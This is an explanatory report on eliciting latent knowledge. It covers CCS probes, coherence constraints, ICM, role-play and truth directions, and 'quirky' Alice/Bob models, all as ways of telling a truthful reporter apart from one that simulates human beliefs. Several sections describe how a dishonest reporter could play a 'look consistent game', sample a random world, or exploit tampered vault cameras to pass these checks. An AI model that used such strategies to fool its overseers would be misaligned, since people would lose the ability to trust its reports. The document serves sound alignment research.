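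Both texts in a pair end with the same word, so a CCS probe that outputs 1 for "Banana" and 0 for "Shed" would give them the same number, and the negation term would be 1. When readers raised this problem, the team explained that the probe had learned a combination of the label and the final word. It outputs 1 if "positive" appears with "Banana" or "negative" with "Shed", and 0 otherwise. Each pair then gets one 1 and one 0, as in Theorem 1. Subtracting the averages leaves this combination intact, because it is 1 for half of the "positive" texts and half of the "negative" ones.

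The added words had less effect in other cases. On a task about the topics of texts, the two simpler searches still did well with Chinchilla. The instruction-tuned version of T5 was also less affected, though some of its CCS probes still learned the distraction.

Richer constraints would remove this distractor, as Farquhar and colleagues expect. Suppose researchers also add "Banana" or "Shed" at random to compound sentences. Whatever the probe answers for A and B, only one answer to "A and B" is consistent with those answers, and a probe that follows the random word gives it half the time. Each inconsistent answer has a penalty of 1, so the average penalty is 0.5 per conjunction (own calculation).

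### Alice's opinions

The second experiment added Alice's randomly chosen opinions to the reviews. The prompt introduced her as an expert whose answers everyone copies. On Chinchilla, the two simpler searches followed her opinion just as CCS did. The reviews' actual sentiment was still visible in the activations, though, where the reviews grouped by Alice's opinion and then separated by sentiment within each group. For the instruction-following T5, the researchers had to state her opinion about five times before the effect was clear.

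The researchers caution that the probe may be detecting only a repeated word, not Alice's belief. Richer constraints could help address this. Alice's stated opinions on compound sentences would fail the conjunction check, as "Banana" does, if they were also random, but would pass if they were consistent. The experiment shows that a search can select an opinion over the right answer under negation symmetry. It doesn't show that this would happen under a richer logic, because it contained no compound sentences.

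In the third experiment, the prompt did not state Alice's opinion on the text to be classified. The task was to choose which of two topics a text was about, such as "company" or "animal". The prompt gave three examples of Alice's answers and explained that she is an anti-capitalist who gives the wrong answer whenever the topic is a company. The researchers then checked the probes' predictions on new texts, half of which were about companies.

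On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting points, predicted Alice's wrong answers for companies while remaining accurate on other topics. The two simpler searches mostly gave the correct topic. On the instruction-following T5, the probes were accurate for companies too. On the original T5, they mostly learned whether a text was about a company.

This experiment avoids the problem of a repeated word, but it doesn't clearly concern belief. According to the prompt, Alice *wants to avoid saying* "company", so she may know what the text is about. The texts the probes compared also ended with a statement that Alice says "Choice 1" or "Choice 2". If Alice would say "Choice 2", that statement is true even when Choice 2 is the wrong topic. A probe that predicts her answer could therefore be correctly reporting whether the sentence is true as written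 (own reading of the prompt).

The team also tried to find a case where CCS clearly discovered someone's beliefs. They wrote statements associated with a political stance and its mistaken beliefs, and looked for a probe that followed them, but instead found many inconsistent probes with low accuracy. They still gave their original hypothesis a probability of about 90–95%, except for one member who gave it 75%, but they were less confident than before the experiment.

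In a poll, five of the six authors put more than 95% on CCS being unlikely to help directly with implementing alignment strategies, and 70% on the same being true of consistency-based searches without labels in general. The 70% figure is the relevant one here, since it covers searches that use constraints on compound sentences. The experiments are good evidence that negation symmetry doesn't determine what a search finds, but the prediction that richer constraints will also fail rests mainly on the argument about simulated agents.

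It is also unclear whether Chinchilla has beliefs of its own to find, because it is a base model, trained only to predict text. One reader objected that such a model contains only simulations of the people who write text. Another disagreed, with a story about children who expect to find cookies in the kitchen, unaware that their father has eaten them all. To predict what happens when the children go in, a model has to keep track of the fact that the cookies are gone, which none of the children know. One of the researchers agreed that the lack of models trained to act as agents was a significant limitation, but did not think it changed the conceptual argument much.

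### A model's own beliefs and its characters' beliefs

Farquhar and colleagues considered it moderately plausible that models store their own knowledge differently from the knowledge they attribute to others, but they tried and failed to think of a way to search for that difference. Newer studies have looked at what happens to truth probes when a model plays a character, and the results are mixed.

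*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* gives Burns some support. Its experiments had language models play 15 historical characters, including Darwin, and applied a truth probe to falsehoods that each character would have believed. In one version, the researchers trained Llama 3.3 on 300 answers in each character's voice. The model then identified itself as the character in 98.4% of its answers to questions about its identity. But the character's false beliefs rose by only 0.05 on the probe's scale, where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. So the model could speak as Darwin without the probe scoring Darwin's mistakes as true.

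The separation was incomplete, because for all 15 characters this training still favoured falsehoods the character would have believed over similar ones it would have rejected. A more thorough kind of character training raised the false beliefs by 0.124. The largest change, a rise of 0.28 for falsehoods about historical atrocities, came from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly much more widely.

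This result also concerns a different contrast from the one in the vault. The probe was trained on statements that educated people today can label, so what it detects could just as well be modern human opinion as truth. The probe does not reproduce Darwin's errors, which shows that a model can separate its default view from a character's, but not whether that default view is the model's own belief or that of a well-informed modern person.

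Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found something closer to what Farquhar and colleagues would predict. They looked for a factuality direction in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, using yes-or-no questions with known answers. A direction found using these questions alone reversed when the model was told that it was "opposite day" and that it should give wrong answers. So they added opposite-day prompts to the training data, to find a direction that tracks facts even when the expected answer is false.

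They then replayed conversations in which an AI comes to describe itself as conscious, or talks about the power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The direction still separated facts from falsehoods on general questions, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum, but it reversed on questions about the subject of the conversation, so that false answers looked factual. A science-fiction story in the context had a much weaker effect when the text clearly presented it as fiction.

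A coherence check run during such a conversation could therefore find the direction that normally represents truth and get the character's answers from it. But the conversation may have changed what the model itself believes, so the reversal doesn't prove that the model stores a character's beliefs in place of its own. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains that these two possibilities are hard to tell apart because a change of context easily modifies a model's beliefs, and models also readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

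Both sets of experiments suggest that a model can treat something as pretence while keeping its representation of the facts mostly unchanged. It is less clear why the conversations in Gemma had such a large effect when short first-person examples in Llama did not. This may be because the conversations argued for the same claims that the researchers later tested.

Burns's third hypothesis also assumes that "the model's own belief" refers to one thing. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) discusses attributing beliefs to the base model, to one instance of it with a particular text in its context, or to the model while it plays a particular persona. Its experiments let a model reason for a while, then compared the beliefs of several separate continuations started from the same point. The beliefs changed meaningfully during the reasoning, so it sometimes makes sense to attribute them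 to an instance rather than to the base model. If so, the shortlist might contain several features that could equally well be called the model's own belief, and a few extra bits would not determine which one researchers should want.

Farquhar and colleagues offer a more practical standard. They look for whatever in the model causes its predictions to be consistently successful. In the vault, that would be the part of the calculation that takes the theft into account. These studies don't test for it directly, because they score agreement with facts that people already know. On balance, the studies support Burns's view that role-play need not overwrite the truth, but they don't test his claim about a short list. Gemma's reversals also show that the same direction can give different people's answers at different times.

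### Learning to look consistent

What the model already stores matters less with a trained reporter, because the reporter can do its own calculations. Christiano and colleagues hoped that comparing its answers across many scenes would make dishonesty computationally demanding. An ordinary human simulator handles each scene separately and gives the answer a person would find convincing. If the check compares randomly chosen scenes, the reporter has no information about which other answers it must agree with, and the number of possible combinations is enormous. Answering honestly might then be the easiest way to stay consistent.

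In their example, a robber will steal the diamond unless the SmartVault stops him, and some of the vault's actions share a harmless-looking property X, such as repeatedly accessing one location in memory. The predictor has learned that X can corrupt the camera. The human can see X but doesn't know that it can affect the camera, and thinks tampering and a successful defence each have a 1% chance.

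When X is present, the predictor gives the diamond about a 50% chance of looking safe. If it does look safe, the simulated human concludes that something unlikely happened and divides the probability evenly between tampering and a successful defence. The table compares the two reporters' answers, averaged over all scenes with X.

| Given X | Human-belief reporter | Truthful reporter |
|---|---|---|
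| The camera was tampered with | 25% | 49% |
| The diamond is safe | 25% | 1% |
| Both | about 0.25% | about 0.5% |
| Both, if the two were unrelated | about 6% | about 0.5% |

(Christiano and colleagues give 0.5% for both under the human-belief reporter. The table uses a recalculation from their other numbers, and the argument is the same either way.)

The human-belief reporter's answers imply that tampering and a successful defence almost never happen together, though nothing in the world prevents it. A person who looked at many scenes might find this suspicious. The answers are still coherent, because they come from a single probability distribution over four cases: tampering only, a safe diamond only, both, and neither. The check can expose even an idealized human simulator because it assumes that the two events should be unrelated, which is an assumption about robbers and cameras, not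 a rule of logic.

A dishonest reporter could learn to fix the problem. It would start with the simulated human's probabilities, look for properties like X that produce suspicious correlations, and adjust the probabilities to remove each correlation without changing what they imply about the footage. It would continue until its loss was low enough. Christiano and colleagues call this playing the "look consistent game". They described the strategy only roughly, and thought some other check might still give honest reporting a large advantage.

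### What the repair costs

Most of this work depends only on the human's model of the world, which could be tiny compared with the predictor. But to adjust a correlation in the right direction, the reporter has to compute whether the human overestimates or underestimates the chance that the diamond will look safe. The obvious way to do this is to run the predictor on several scenes with X, which could take more computation than answering honestly.

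Christiano and colleagues suggest that the reporter could instead use an intermediate model that understands slightly more than the human. In their example, the human's model has N nodes, the intermediate model has 2N, and the predictor has a trillion times N. If computation is proportional to the number of nodes visited, running the intermediate model 1,000 times takes as much computation as visiting 2,000N nodes. A truthful reporter that has to visit every node in the predictor needs 500 million times as much computation as that, while one that can look up the answer in 1,000N nodes needs half as much (own calculation). The comparison therefore depends less on the predictor's size than on how much of the predictor the truthful reporter has to use.

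A reader commenting on a prize for work on eliciting latent knowledge objected that the intermediate model would miss too much. It might represent the memory trick but not a more unusual attack that only the predictor represents. In scenes with the memory trick, both reporters would pass the check, and the one that uses less computation would be selected. In scenes with the more unusual attack, the intermediate model could not identify which correlations to repair, so its reporter would fail and the truthful one would pass. The reader concluded that researchers should be able to set a computation penalty that favors the truthful reporter overall.

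The reply was that the intermediate reporter only has to be slightly worse on consistency, because it makes up the difference in speed. A simple formula shows what this disagreement depends on (own derivation). Let f be the share of scenes with attacks that the intermediate model doesn't understand, and q its average penalty in those scenes. Let e be the truthful reporter's average penalty, which can be above zero if the people designing the check are wrong about which correlations are suspicious. If λ is the weight on computing cost, the truthful reporter has the lower total loss when

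f × q − e > λ × (truthful reporter's cost − intermediate reporter's cost).

Suppose strange attacks occur in 1% of scenes and bring a penalty of 0.2, so the left side is 0.002 when e is zero. If the truthful reporter's extra computation adds 0.01 to its loss, the intermediate reporter has the lower loss. Reducing λ to a tenth of its value lowers that addition to 0.001, and the truthful reporter then has the lower loss. But if e is 0.003, the left side is negative, and the truthful reporter has the higher loss even if its extra computation adds nothing.

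The person defending the counterexample also noted that people will be systematically wrong about some correlations, so a reporter that adjusts its answers to fit those mistaken beliefs could look more consistent than one that reports the facts.

The reader also asked why an intermediate model with twice as many nodes as the human's would correct most of the discrepancies, when the predictor has a trillion times as many. According to the reply, the predictor isn't that much better at predicting, and even a vague guess at the human's error removes most of a correlation. The largest correlations probably come from the human's largest errors, which a slightly better model is likely to detect. This is plausible for average performance, but the attacks that matter in the vault are the ones a planner selects because they look good to people. If the planner's search favours attacks the intermediate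 model doesn't capture, f could be much higher than in ordinary scenes.

The reader also suggested a mixed reporter, which would use the intermediate model when that model understands everything relevant and translate from the predictor otherwise. This reporter would be acceptable because it would give wrong answers only if it was wrong about what the intermediate model understands.

Finally, the reader asked whether the counterexample would survive a check that always gave the truthful reporter the lowest expected penalty. The respondent wasn't sure but suspected it would. Coherence constraints meet this condition whenever the truthful reporter is coherent, because its penalty is then zero, the lowest possible. But the idealized human simulator also gets zero, and it doesn't need an intermediate model. With the penalties tied, training will favour the human simulator whenever reasoning like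 an idealized human takes less computation than translating the predictor's knowledge.

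## Running the check on language models

Burns worried in 2022 that language models might handle compound sentences too poorly for a linear probe to use such sentences. Researchers can test this without changing the CCS loss by joining sentences with known answers into conjunctions and disjunctions, then measuring how well a probe separates the true compounds from the false ones.

### "And" and "or" on TruthfulQA

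One researcher did this with TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a misconception. Each question has several correct and several incorrect answers. The researcher joined two answers to the same question with "and" or "or", asked Llama 2 and Llama 3 (both with 70 billion parameters) whether the combination was correct, and trained probes on a middle layer. There were about 1,600 prompts of each kind, half of them correct. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

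| Model | Sentences tested | CCS trained on simple answers | CCS trained on the same kind | Random probe | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Simple | 75.9 | 75.9 | 60.2 | 97.9 |
| Llama 2 | "And" | 74.8 | 61.7 | 58.4 | 97.4 |
| Llama 2 | "Or" | 63.8 | 61.5 | 56.4 | 97.2 |
| Llama 3 | Simple | 75.9 | 75.9 | 65.4 | 97.7 |
| Llama 3 | "And" | 75.0 | 75.2 | 57.3 | 97.2 |
| Llama 3 | "Or" | 61.0 | 60.0 | 55.1 | 96.9 |

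The supervised probes, which learned from the correct labels, reached about 97% on compounds. The activations therefore record whether a compound answer is correct, which largely settles Burns's worry for these models. But each probe learned from a different kind of sentence, so the probes may not all have used the same direction.

CCS found much less. On Llama 2, CCS probes trained on conjunctions were little more accurate on conjunctions than probes with random weights. (Random probes score above 50%, presumably because the researcher counted the better of the two possible labellings.) On Llama 3, CCS transferred well between simple answers and conjunctions, but its accuracy stayed near 60% on disjunctions. The researcher suspects that the inclusive and exclusive readings of "or" got mixed up.

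Training did not require any of these probes to be coherent. Some were trained on compound sentences, but always with the original loss, which compares the "True" and "False" endings of a single prompt and has no term comparing "A and B" with A or with B. The researcher proposed adding such terms in future work, in the product form that holds only for independent sentences.

The accuracies are still weak evidence about coherence. Suppose a reporter gets 76% of simple answers right, makes its errors independently, and labels every compound as logic requires. It accepts a true conjunction only if it accepts both parts, which happens 0.76² = 58% of the time. It correctly rejects a conjunction with one false part 82% of the time, and one with two false parts 94% of the time. If half the conjunctions are true, its accuracy is between 70% and 76%, and the range for disjunctions is the same (own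 calculation). Llama 3's 75% on conjunctions is consistent with a coherent probe, but its 61% on disjunctions is too low. A proper check would compare the probe's probabilities for A, B and the compound, but the researcher did not report them.

TruthfulQA is better than most datasets for detecting a reporter of human beliefs, because a reporter of popular misconceptions would get many of its questions wrong. The CCS probes were wrong about a quarter of the time on simple answers. If most of those errors matched popular misconceptions, that would suggest the probes were reporting human beliefs, but the researcher measured only accuracy. Even a perfect score would not rule out a reporter of what well-informed people believe, since well-informed people wrote the answer key.

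### Probes and irrelevant text

*Truth-value judgment in language models* tests another kind of consistency, which is whether a probe's answer changes as it should with the sentences before it. Each test item has a premise and a hypothesis, such as "Four children are playing in some water" and "The children are wet". The premise effect is the difference between the probability the probe gives the hypothesis on its own and the probability it gives after the premise. The researchers then replaced the premise with random characters or an unrelated sentence, which should leave the probability the same as with no premise. They divided any change by the premise effect to get an error score. An error of 1 means that irrelevant text had as large an effect as the real premise.

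On Llama 2 7B, probes trained without premises often had errors near 1. Training with premises reduced the errors. For a supervised probe on school science questions, the error for random characters fell from 1.04 to 0.52. By this report's rough calculation, that is still a shift of about 0.2 in the probability, or about 0.045 when squared. The penalty was 0.04 for the person who gave "bank teller" 0.2 and "feminist bank teller" 0.4, so random characters can distort the judgments of a probe trained on correct answers about as much as the Linda problem distorts a person's.

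The probability axioms do not imply that random characters are irrelevant, so this is not strictly a coherence constraint. Another test comes closer to one. If a premise entails the hypothesis, learning that the premise is false cannot make the hypothesis more probable. On this test, the same kind of probe had an error of only 0.08 for the science questions, but 0.79 for descriptions of pictures. For the picture descriptions, text calling a supporting premise "incorrect" raised the average probability of the hypothesis from 0.51 to 0.81, nearly as much as text calling it "correct".

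The researchers also compared the language model OLMo with a version trained to follow instructions. In the later layers of the instruction-trained version, the probes depended more on what the text asserted. This suggests that the training makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true even when it would judge otherwise. A probe on such a model may be reporting the claims in the text, and the experiments cannot show whose beliefs the probes found.

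### Labels that predict each other

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, put a consistency rule into the search itself. Their algorithm, internal coherence maximization (ICM), does not use a probe. It looks for a set of true-or-false labels for a whole dataset, and the researchers then fine-tune the model on those labels. It tries to maximize this score:

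score = α × mutual predictability − number of inconsistent pairs

Mutual predictability is the sum, over all examples, of the log probability the model assigns to an example's label when shown every other example with its label. A set of labels scores well if they all follow a single idea that the model recognizes, such as mathematical correctness. A pair of examples is inconsistent if its labels break a simple rule, for instance that two different answers to the same question cannot both be true. α sets the balance between mutual predictability and consistency, and Wen and colleagues usually started with α = 50.

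There are far too many sets of labels to try them all, so ICM starts with about eight random labels and adds examples one at a time. Each new example gets the label with the highest probability under the model, given the other labelled examples. If that label is inconsistent with another example's label, the algorithm tries the consistent ways of relabelling the pair and takes the one with the best score. It keeps a change that raises the score and sometimes keeps one that lowers it, though less often as the search goes on. It can also relabel earlier examples, so a few bad labels at the start do little harm.

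On TruthfulQA, with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, ICM reached 90.9% accuracy, compared with 63.0% for CCS and 92.0% for fine-tuning on the benchmark's answer key rather than on crowd workers' labels. Wen and colleagues compared ICM with ordinary human labels on Alpaca, where the task is to pick the more helpful and harmless of two replies. ICM got 68.0%, and the human labels got 65.5%.

The consistency rule explains little of this. When Wen and colleagues removed it, results on TruthfulQA became only moderately worse, but on Alpaca the search almost always collapsed into giving every example the same label. They conclude that the results come mostly from mutual predictability and that the consistency rule mainly prevents such collapses. The rule is weaker than the constraints on compound sentences. It also isn't purely logical, because TruthfulQA lists several correct answers to a question,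 so two different answers can both be true.

A smaller experiment is more relevant to human belief. Wen and colleagues used pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, where the task was to identify the man's post. Five human annotators gave perfectly consistent labels, but only 60% were correct on the test examples. ICM reached 79.7%, close to the 80.5% from training on the correct labels. ICM did not return the human labels even though they were consistent, so something other than consistency must have ruled them out.

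Mutual predictability may not reject human beliefs in general. The annotators labeled only 53.8% of the training examples correctly, which is close to guessing. Unlike common beliefs, guesses follow no idea that a model could recognize. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) treats ICM and several related methods as maximizing "coherence", but defines this as the joint likelihood of a model's behaviours under the pretrained model. By that standard, a widely repeated falsehood can be very coherent. Its main theorem is that such methods succeed when the pretrained model closely approximates the process that generated the data. That condition is hard to meet on questions where the people who wrote the training text were wrong.

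In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) found that methods of this kind often follow whatever feature stands out most. They tested CCS and other probes, along with a substitute for ICM that needs less compute, in which a model repeatedly labels examples using its own earlier labels. In one test, the model had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a maths problem, and the prompt said that a character agreed with a randomly chosen one. Mentioning the character's view lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points, while extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than 5.

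Another test used a prompt about whether political statements were factually correct. Almost every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their correctness.

A richer logic might remove that particular error, because political leaning, unlike a party supporter's beliefs, has no obvious reason to combine under "and" and "or" the way truth does. Canavan and colleagues did not study consistency properties more sophisticated than those in CCS and their substitute for ICM, so we can't tell from their results how much adding compound statements would help.

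### How coherent the models' answers are

The check works better on models whose own beliefs are coherent. However, early work by Zhu and Griffiths (2024), *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, reported that models often broke the rules of probability, and in ways that resembled human errors.

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, looked inside a model for probabilities more coherent than the ones it states. They asked the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 for the probability of a dice event, such as rolling a 5, and separately for the probability of rolling anything else. They then trained a network to compress the model's activations into a few variables, and required that reversing the sign of the first variable turn the activations for an event into those for its opposite. They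 converted that variable to a probability by reading it as log-odds (the logarithm of the odds). On new questions, the sum of the model's two stated probabilities differed from 1 by 0.137 on average, compared with 0.038 for the probabilities read from the variable.

However, accuracy did not improve, with a mean squared error of 0.093 for the stated answers and 0.101 for the recovered ones. Dividing each pair of stated answers by its total, which requires no knowledge of dice, reduced the incoherence to 0.002. The method also imposes only the rule for negation. Zhu and colleagues could compare the answers with the true probabilities, but people who know how to calculate dice odds would give the same numbers, so the test includes no human belief that differs from the truth.

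Newer models do better. *LogiConBench* tested 14 models, the newest from 2025, on whether they could tell if a set of true-or-false labels for two to five statements leads to a contradiction. The best models got about 85–95% right. In a harder version, the model has to list every consistent set of labels, which amounts to listing the worlds that the statements allow. GPT-5, the best model on this task, gave a complete and correct list only 34% of the time on average, and 16% with five statements. Both tasks measure how well a model reasons about statements it has been given, so neither shows whether the model's own beliefs are consistent.

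The most recent measurement does concern models' own judgments. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, asked seven current models about things they had to infer from records in the prompt. A model might see reports on a claim from a source that could be careful or careless, along with that source's record of past reports. In separate conversations, the model then estimates each probability in this equation:

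p(claim) = p(careful) × p(claim given careful) + p(careless) × p(claim given careless)

Potash compared the direct answer on the left with the result of the calculation on the right. The table gives the gap for five of the models in log-odds, where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points for probabilities near 50%. The persistent gap is an estimate of what remains after removing the variation caused by rewording the question. It comes from a subset of the questions and gives more weight to large errors, so it can exceed the average gap.

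| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Average error against the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from its own calculations by 1.5 percentage points on average. The students in Costello and Watts's weather experiment violated additivity by 26.5 points on average. The comparison is rough because the questions were very different, but a reporter that copied ordinary people's estimates would probably incur a much larger penalty than one that copied the best models' answers. The penalty therefore helps rule out a crude reporter of human beliefs, but not an idealized one.

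The last column shows that coherent models can still be inaccurate. The two most coherent models had errors several times larger than their incoherence. Within each model, larger gaps went with larger errors, with rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, since two answers that differ cannot both be right. A large gap therefore reveals an error without any labels. However, a small gap does not guarantee accuracy. When GPT-6.1 Sol's gap was at most 0.1, its answers were still off by 0.25 on average.

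Some of the largest gaps came from claims with several parts, where only verbal hints indicated how reliable the sources were. Claude Haiku 5.5 tended to give these conjunctions more probability than its other answers implied, as people do in the Linda problem. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave them less, so models don't simply reproduce the human error.

The model wrote these answers, usually after hundreds or thousands of words of reasoning, and answers from a probe on the same model could be much less coherent. Potash also gives the model all the relevant evidence in the prompt. A careful person reading the same records would reach the same answers, so the truthful reporter and the idealized human simulator agree on every question.

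### A false believer called Bob

To tell the two reporters apart, one needs questions with two known sets of answers, one true and one systematically false. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built models with both. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 datasets. When the name Alice appears in the prompt, the model gives correct answers, and when the name Bob appears, it makes systematic errors. (This Alice is unrelated to the one whose opinions misled the probes of Farquhar and colleagues.)

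They then tried to read the truth from the activations in Bob's prompts, using the hardest quarter of the questions. They scored each probe on a scale where 0 is the performance of a probe trained on Bob's answers and 1 is that of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best supervised probe, trained only on Alice's easy questions, scored 0.75. CCS scored 0.54 with the same training data, but only 0.15 when trained on Alice's and Bob's prompts together, which is closer to practical use.

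The score of 0.15 is not enough to show that CCS found Bob's beliefs. A probe trained on Bob's answers ranks true statements above false ones about 53% of the time, hardly better than chance, so a probe that found nothing would get almost the same score as one that found Bob's beliefs. Distinguishing these cases requires measuring agreement with Bob as well as agreement with the truth.

The datasets also contain no compound sentences, so they don't show whether a richer logic would reject Bob. For two of the datasets, one can work out the answer from Bob's rules (own derivation).

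In the addition dataset, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high. He thinks 23 + 45 is 78, and he rejects 68. Suppose he combines these opinions logically, accepting "A and B" exactly when he accepts both parts. His labels then describe a complete world in which "+" means something slightly different, so his penalty is zero on every coherence constraint. He also obeys the rule from ICM, because he accepts only one result for each sum.

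Adding a law of arithmetic to the check exposes Bob's inconsistency. By his rule, 1 + 2 = 4, 4 + 10 = 24 and 2 + 10 = 22. If (1 + 2) + 10 equals 1 + (2 + 10), these three claims imply that 1 + 22 = 24, but Bob thinks that 1 + 22 is 33. He gives 1 to the three premises and 0 to their conclusion, so his penalty is 1. Finding this inconsistency doesn't require knowing the correct sums, but it does require knowing that grouping does not matter in addition, and there is no comparable law about thieves and cameras.

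In another dataset, the question is whether a premise implies or contradicts a hypothesis, and Bob says "contradict" whenever the hypothesis contains a word like "not" or "nobody". If he applies this rule to the whole text of a compound sentence, ordinary logic is enough to show that his answers are inconsistent. He says that a premise implies "the man is asleep" but contradicts "it is not the case that the man is not asleep", although the two are equivalent. He also says that it contradicts "the man is asleep or no dog is barking", which follows from "the man is asleep". The penalty is 1 in both cases.

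However, his rule happens to pass every test on "and", because a conjunction is free of negative words exactly when both its parts are.

| Test | Truth | Bob on sums | Bob on negative words |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" and "no" get opposite values | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conjunction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Disjunction | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Double negation | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Grouping in addition | 0 | 1 | does not apply |

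The entries are the penalties on the worst case. The two Bobs differ in how they treat compound sentences. The first applies a false theory to simple facts and then reasons correctly, while the second reacts to the wording of each sentence. If the second Bob applied his rule only to simple sentences and combined the results logically, he would pass too.

### A test with two targets

To see what happens in practice with the same models, an experimenter would need one set of simple and compound sentences, each labeled with both the correct answer and the answer the false believer would give. The test, which is my own design, could then run as follows.

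1. Fine-tune a model to answer correctly in Alice's prompts and as the false believer in Bob's, with some compound sentences included in both.
2. Train one supervised probe on the correct labels and another on the false believer's labels, using simple sentences in the same mixture of prompts.
3. Measure both probes' penalties on compounds that neither the model nor the probes have trained on.
4. Run the unlabelled search from many random starting points, with and without the compound penalties, and record how often each probe it finds agrees with each target.

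The first step matters because a model fine-tuned only on simple sentences might go back to giving true answers on compound ones. It would then accept two of Bob's sums and reject their conjunction, for a penalty of 1. That penalty would only show that the model had never learned what Bob thinks about compounds, though it could be mistaken for a success of the check.

The two targets should also agree on a good share of the simple sentences. If Bob were wrong about all of them, a probe that had found the truth with its labels reversed would match Bob's answers on every simple sentence, and only compound sentences could distinguish the two.

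It would help to include several false believers. One could copy people's probability judgments, including their mistakes about conjunctions, and another could follow a rule like Bob's rule for sums. The check should reject the first if the truth probe is reasonably clean, because the human errors are large. Logic alone gives no reason to reject the second. Its probe's penalty would differ from the truth probe's only because of noise in the probes or because the model represents one set of beliefs less coherently than the other, so the search might pick either.

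Bob is still a poor stand-in for the person watching the vault, who is right about most things and wrong only where she lacks evidence. A character in a story is a closer match. *Truth-value judgment in language models* describes experiments by Zhu, Zhang and Wang in which linear probes accurately decoded both what a story's main character believed and what was actually true.

Suppose a woman leaves her keys in a locked drawer and someone moves them while she is out. She would assign 1, 1 and 1 to "the keys are in the drawer", "the drawer is locked" and the conjunction of the two. The true values are 0, 1 and 0. Neither set of answers incurs a penalty. If a search with compound constraints still returned the truth across many such stories, some factor other than the constraints would be favoring the truth, and the experimenter could look for it.

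## Adding requirements that coherence does not contain

Every coherent believer passes every coherence constraint, so a test that separates the idealized human simulator from a truthful reporter has to reject some answers that are coherent but false. The researchers have to write this test without knowing which answers are true. They can anchor the reporter's answers to known facts, but this works only where they know more than the simulated person does. Other proposals are meant to work without that advantage.

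### Confidence on hard questions

Burns's suggestion relies on people knowing less than the model. Suppose a search has found two truth-like features, one for the model's beliefs and one for human beliefs, and nobody knows which is which. Burns would compare the two on questions that only a superhuman model could answer. He expected the human feature to be near 50/50 on those, meaning "I don't know", and the model's feature to give a confident yes or no.

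The CCS confidence term penalizes justified uncertainty on ordinary questions, but on questions people can't answer, it can measure the difference between a feature that tracks human beliefs and one that tracks what the model has learned. The penalty is 0.25 for a feature that assigns 0.5 to both a sentence and its negation, but only 0.0004 for one that assigns them 0.98 and 0.02 (own calculation). The test would only compare these two candidates. Researchers can find suitable questions by asking people, but they can't check directly whether the model has learned the answers. If it hasn't, both features stay near 0.5 and the test is inconclusive.

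A suitable question has to be one that the idealized human lacks the evidence to answer. An example might be which of two guards has a copy of the key, if the model has worked this out from sensor readings that nobody looks at. A hard mathematical question would not work, because someone who reasons without error would know whether any given number is prime.

A deceived person can still be confident, though. The person watching the fake footage gives "the diamond is present" a probability of 0.989, and the model gives it about 0, so both pass a test for confidence on this question. The problem is limited, because a search picks one reporter for all questions. If the human feature gives intermediate probabilities on questions about the guards, the test can reject it there, even though it passes on the diamond.

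But a mixed reporter could use the person's beliefs where she is confident and the model's beliefs where she isn't. For example, it might give 0.989 to "the diamond is present" and 0.99 to "the first guard has the key", and treat the two as independent to stay coherent (own example). It would pass the test and still be wrong about the theft. Representing this mixture would be of little use to a model, so a linear probe is unlikely to find it. A trained reporter with its own layers might learn it, because the labels reward human beliefs and the test rewards confidence.

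### Picking a world at random

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* explain how a reporter can also be confident without knowing anything. After publishing the 2021 report, the center offered prizes for solutions and received 197 proposals. Some would reward reporters whose answers vary, since a human simulator gives the same answers for any two scenes with identical footage. For example, they might favour answers that are hard to predict, or that change when the predictor's internal state changes.

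The counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's state as a random seed. It works in four steps:

1. Compute the weights that the person gives to each world after seeing the footage.
2. Turn the predictor's activations into a number between 0 and 1, in a way that has nothing to do with the theft.
3. Use that number to pick one world, so that worlds with more weight come up more often.
4. Answer every question as if that world were the real one.

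The more suspicious of the two people at the screen assigned a probability of 0.495 to "the diamond is present" and 0.505 to a theft hidden by a fake feed. Suppose 1,000 scenes all show a diamond, and a thief has taken it in 100 of them. The table (own calculation) assumes that the model has the information to identify those 100 scenes.

| Reporter | Answer to "the diamond is present" | Coherence penalty | Confidence penalty | Correct yes-or-no answers |
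|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious person | 0.495 every time | 0 | 0.245 | none given |
| World sampler | 1 in about 495 scenes, 0 in about 505 | 0 | 0 | about 496 |
| Truthful reporter | 1 in 900 scenes, 0 in 100 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

The sampler's answers are coherent because they all describe a single world, and confident because everything in that world is either true or false. But they are less accurate than the person's own probabilities. If her probability p is well calibrated, reporting it has an expected squared error of p(1 − p), while answering 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has twice that (own derivation). A bonus for confidence would therefore select the less accurate reporter. The Alignment Research Center points out that the sampler also needs less computation than a truthful reporter whenever simulating the human takes much less computation than translating the predictor's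 state.

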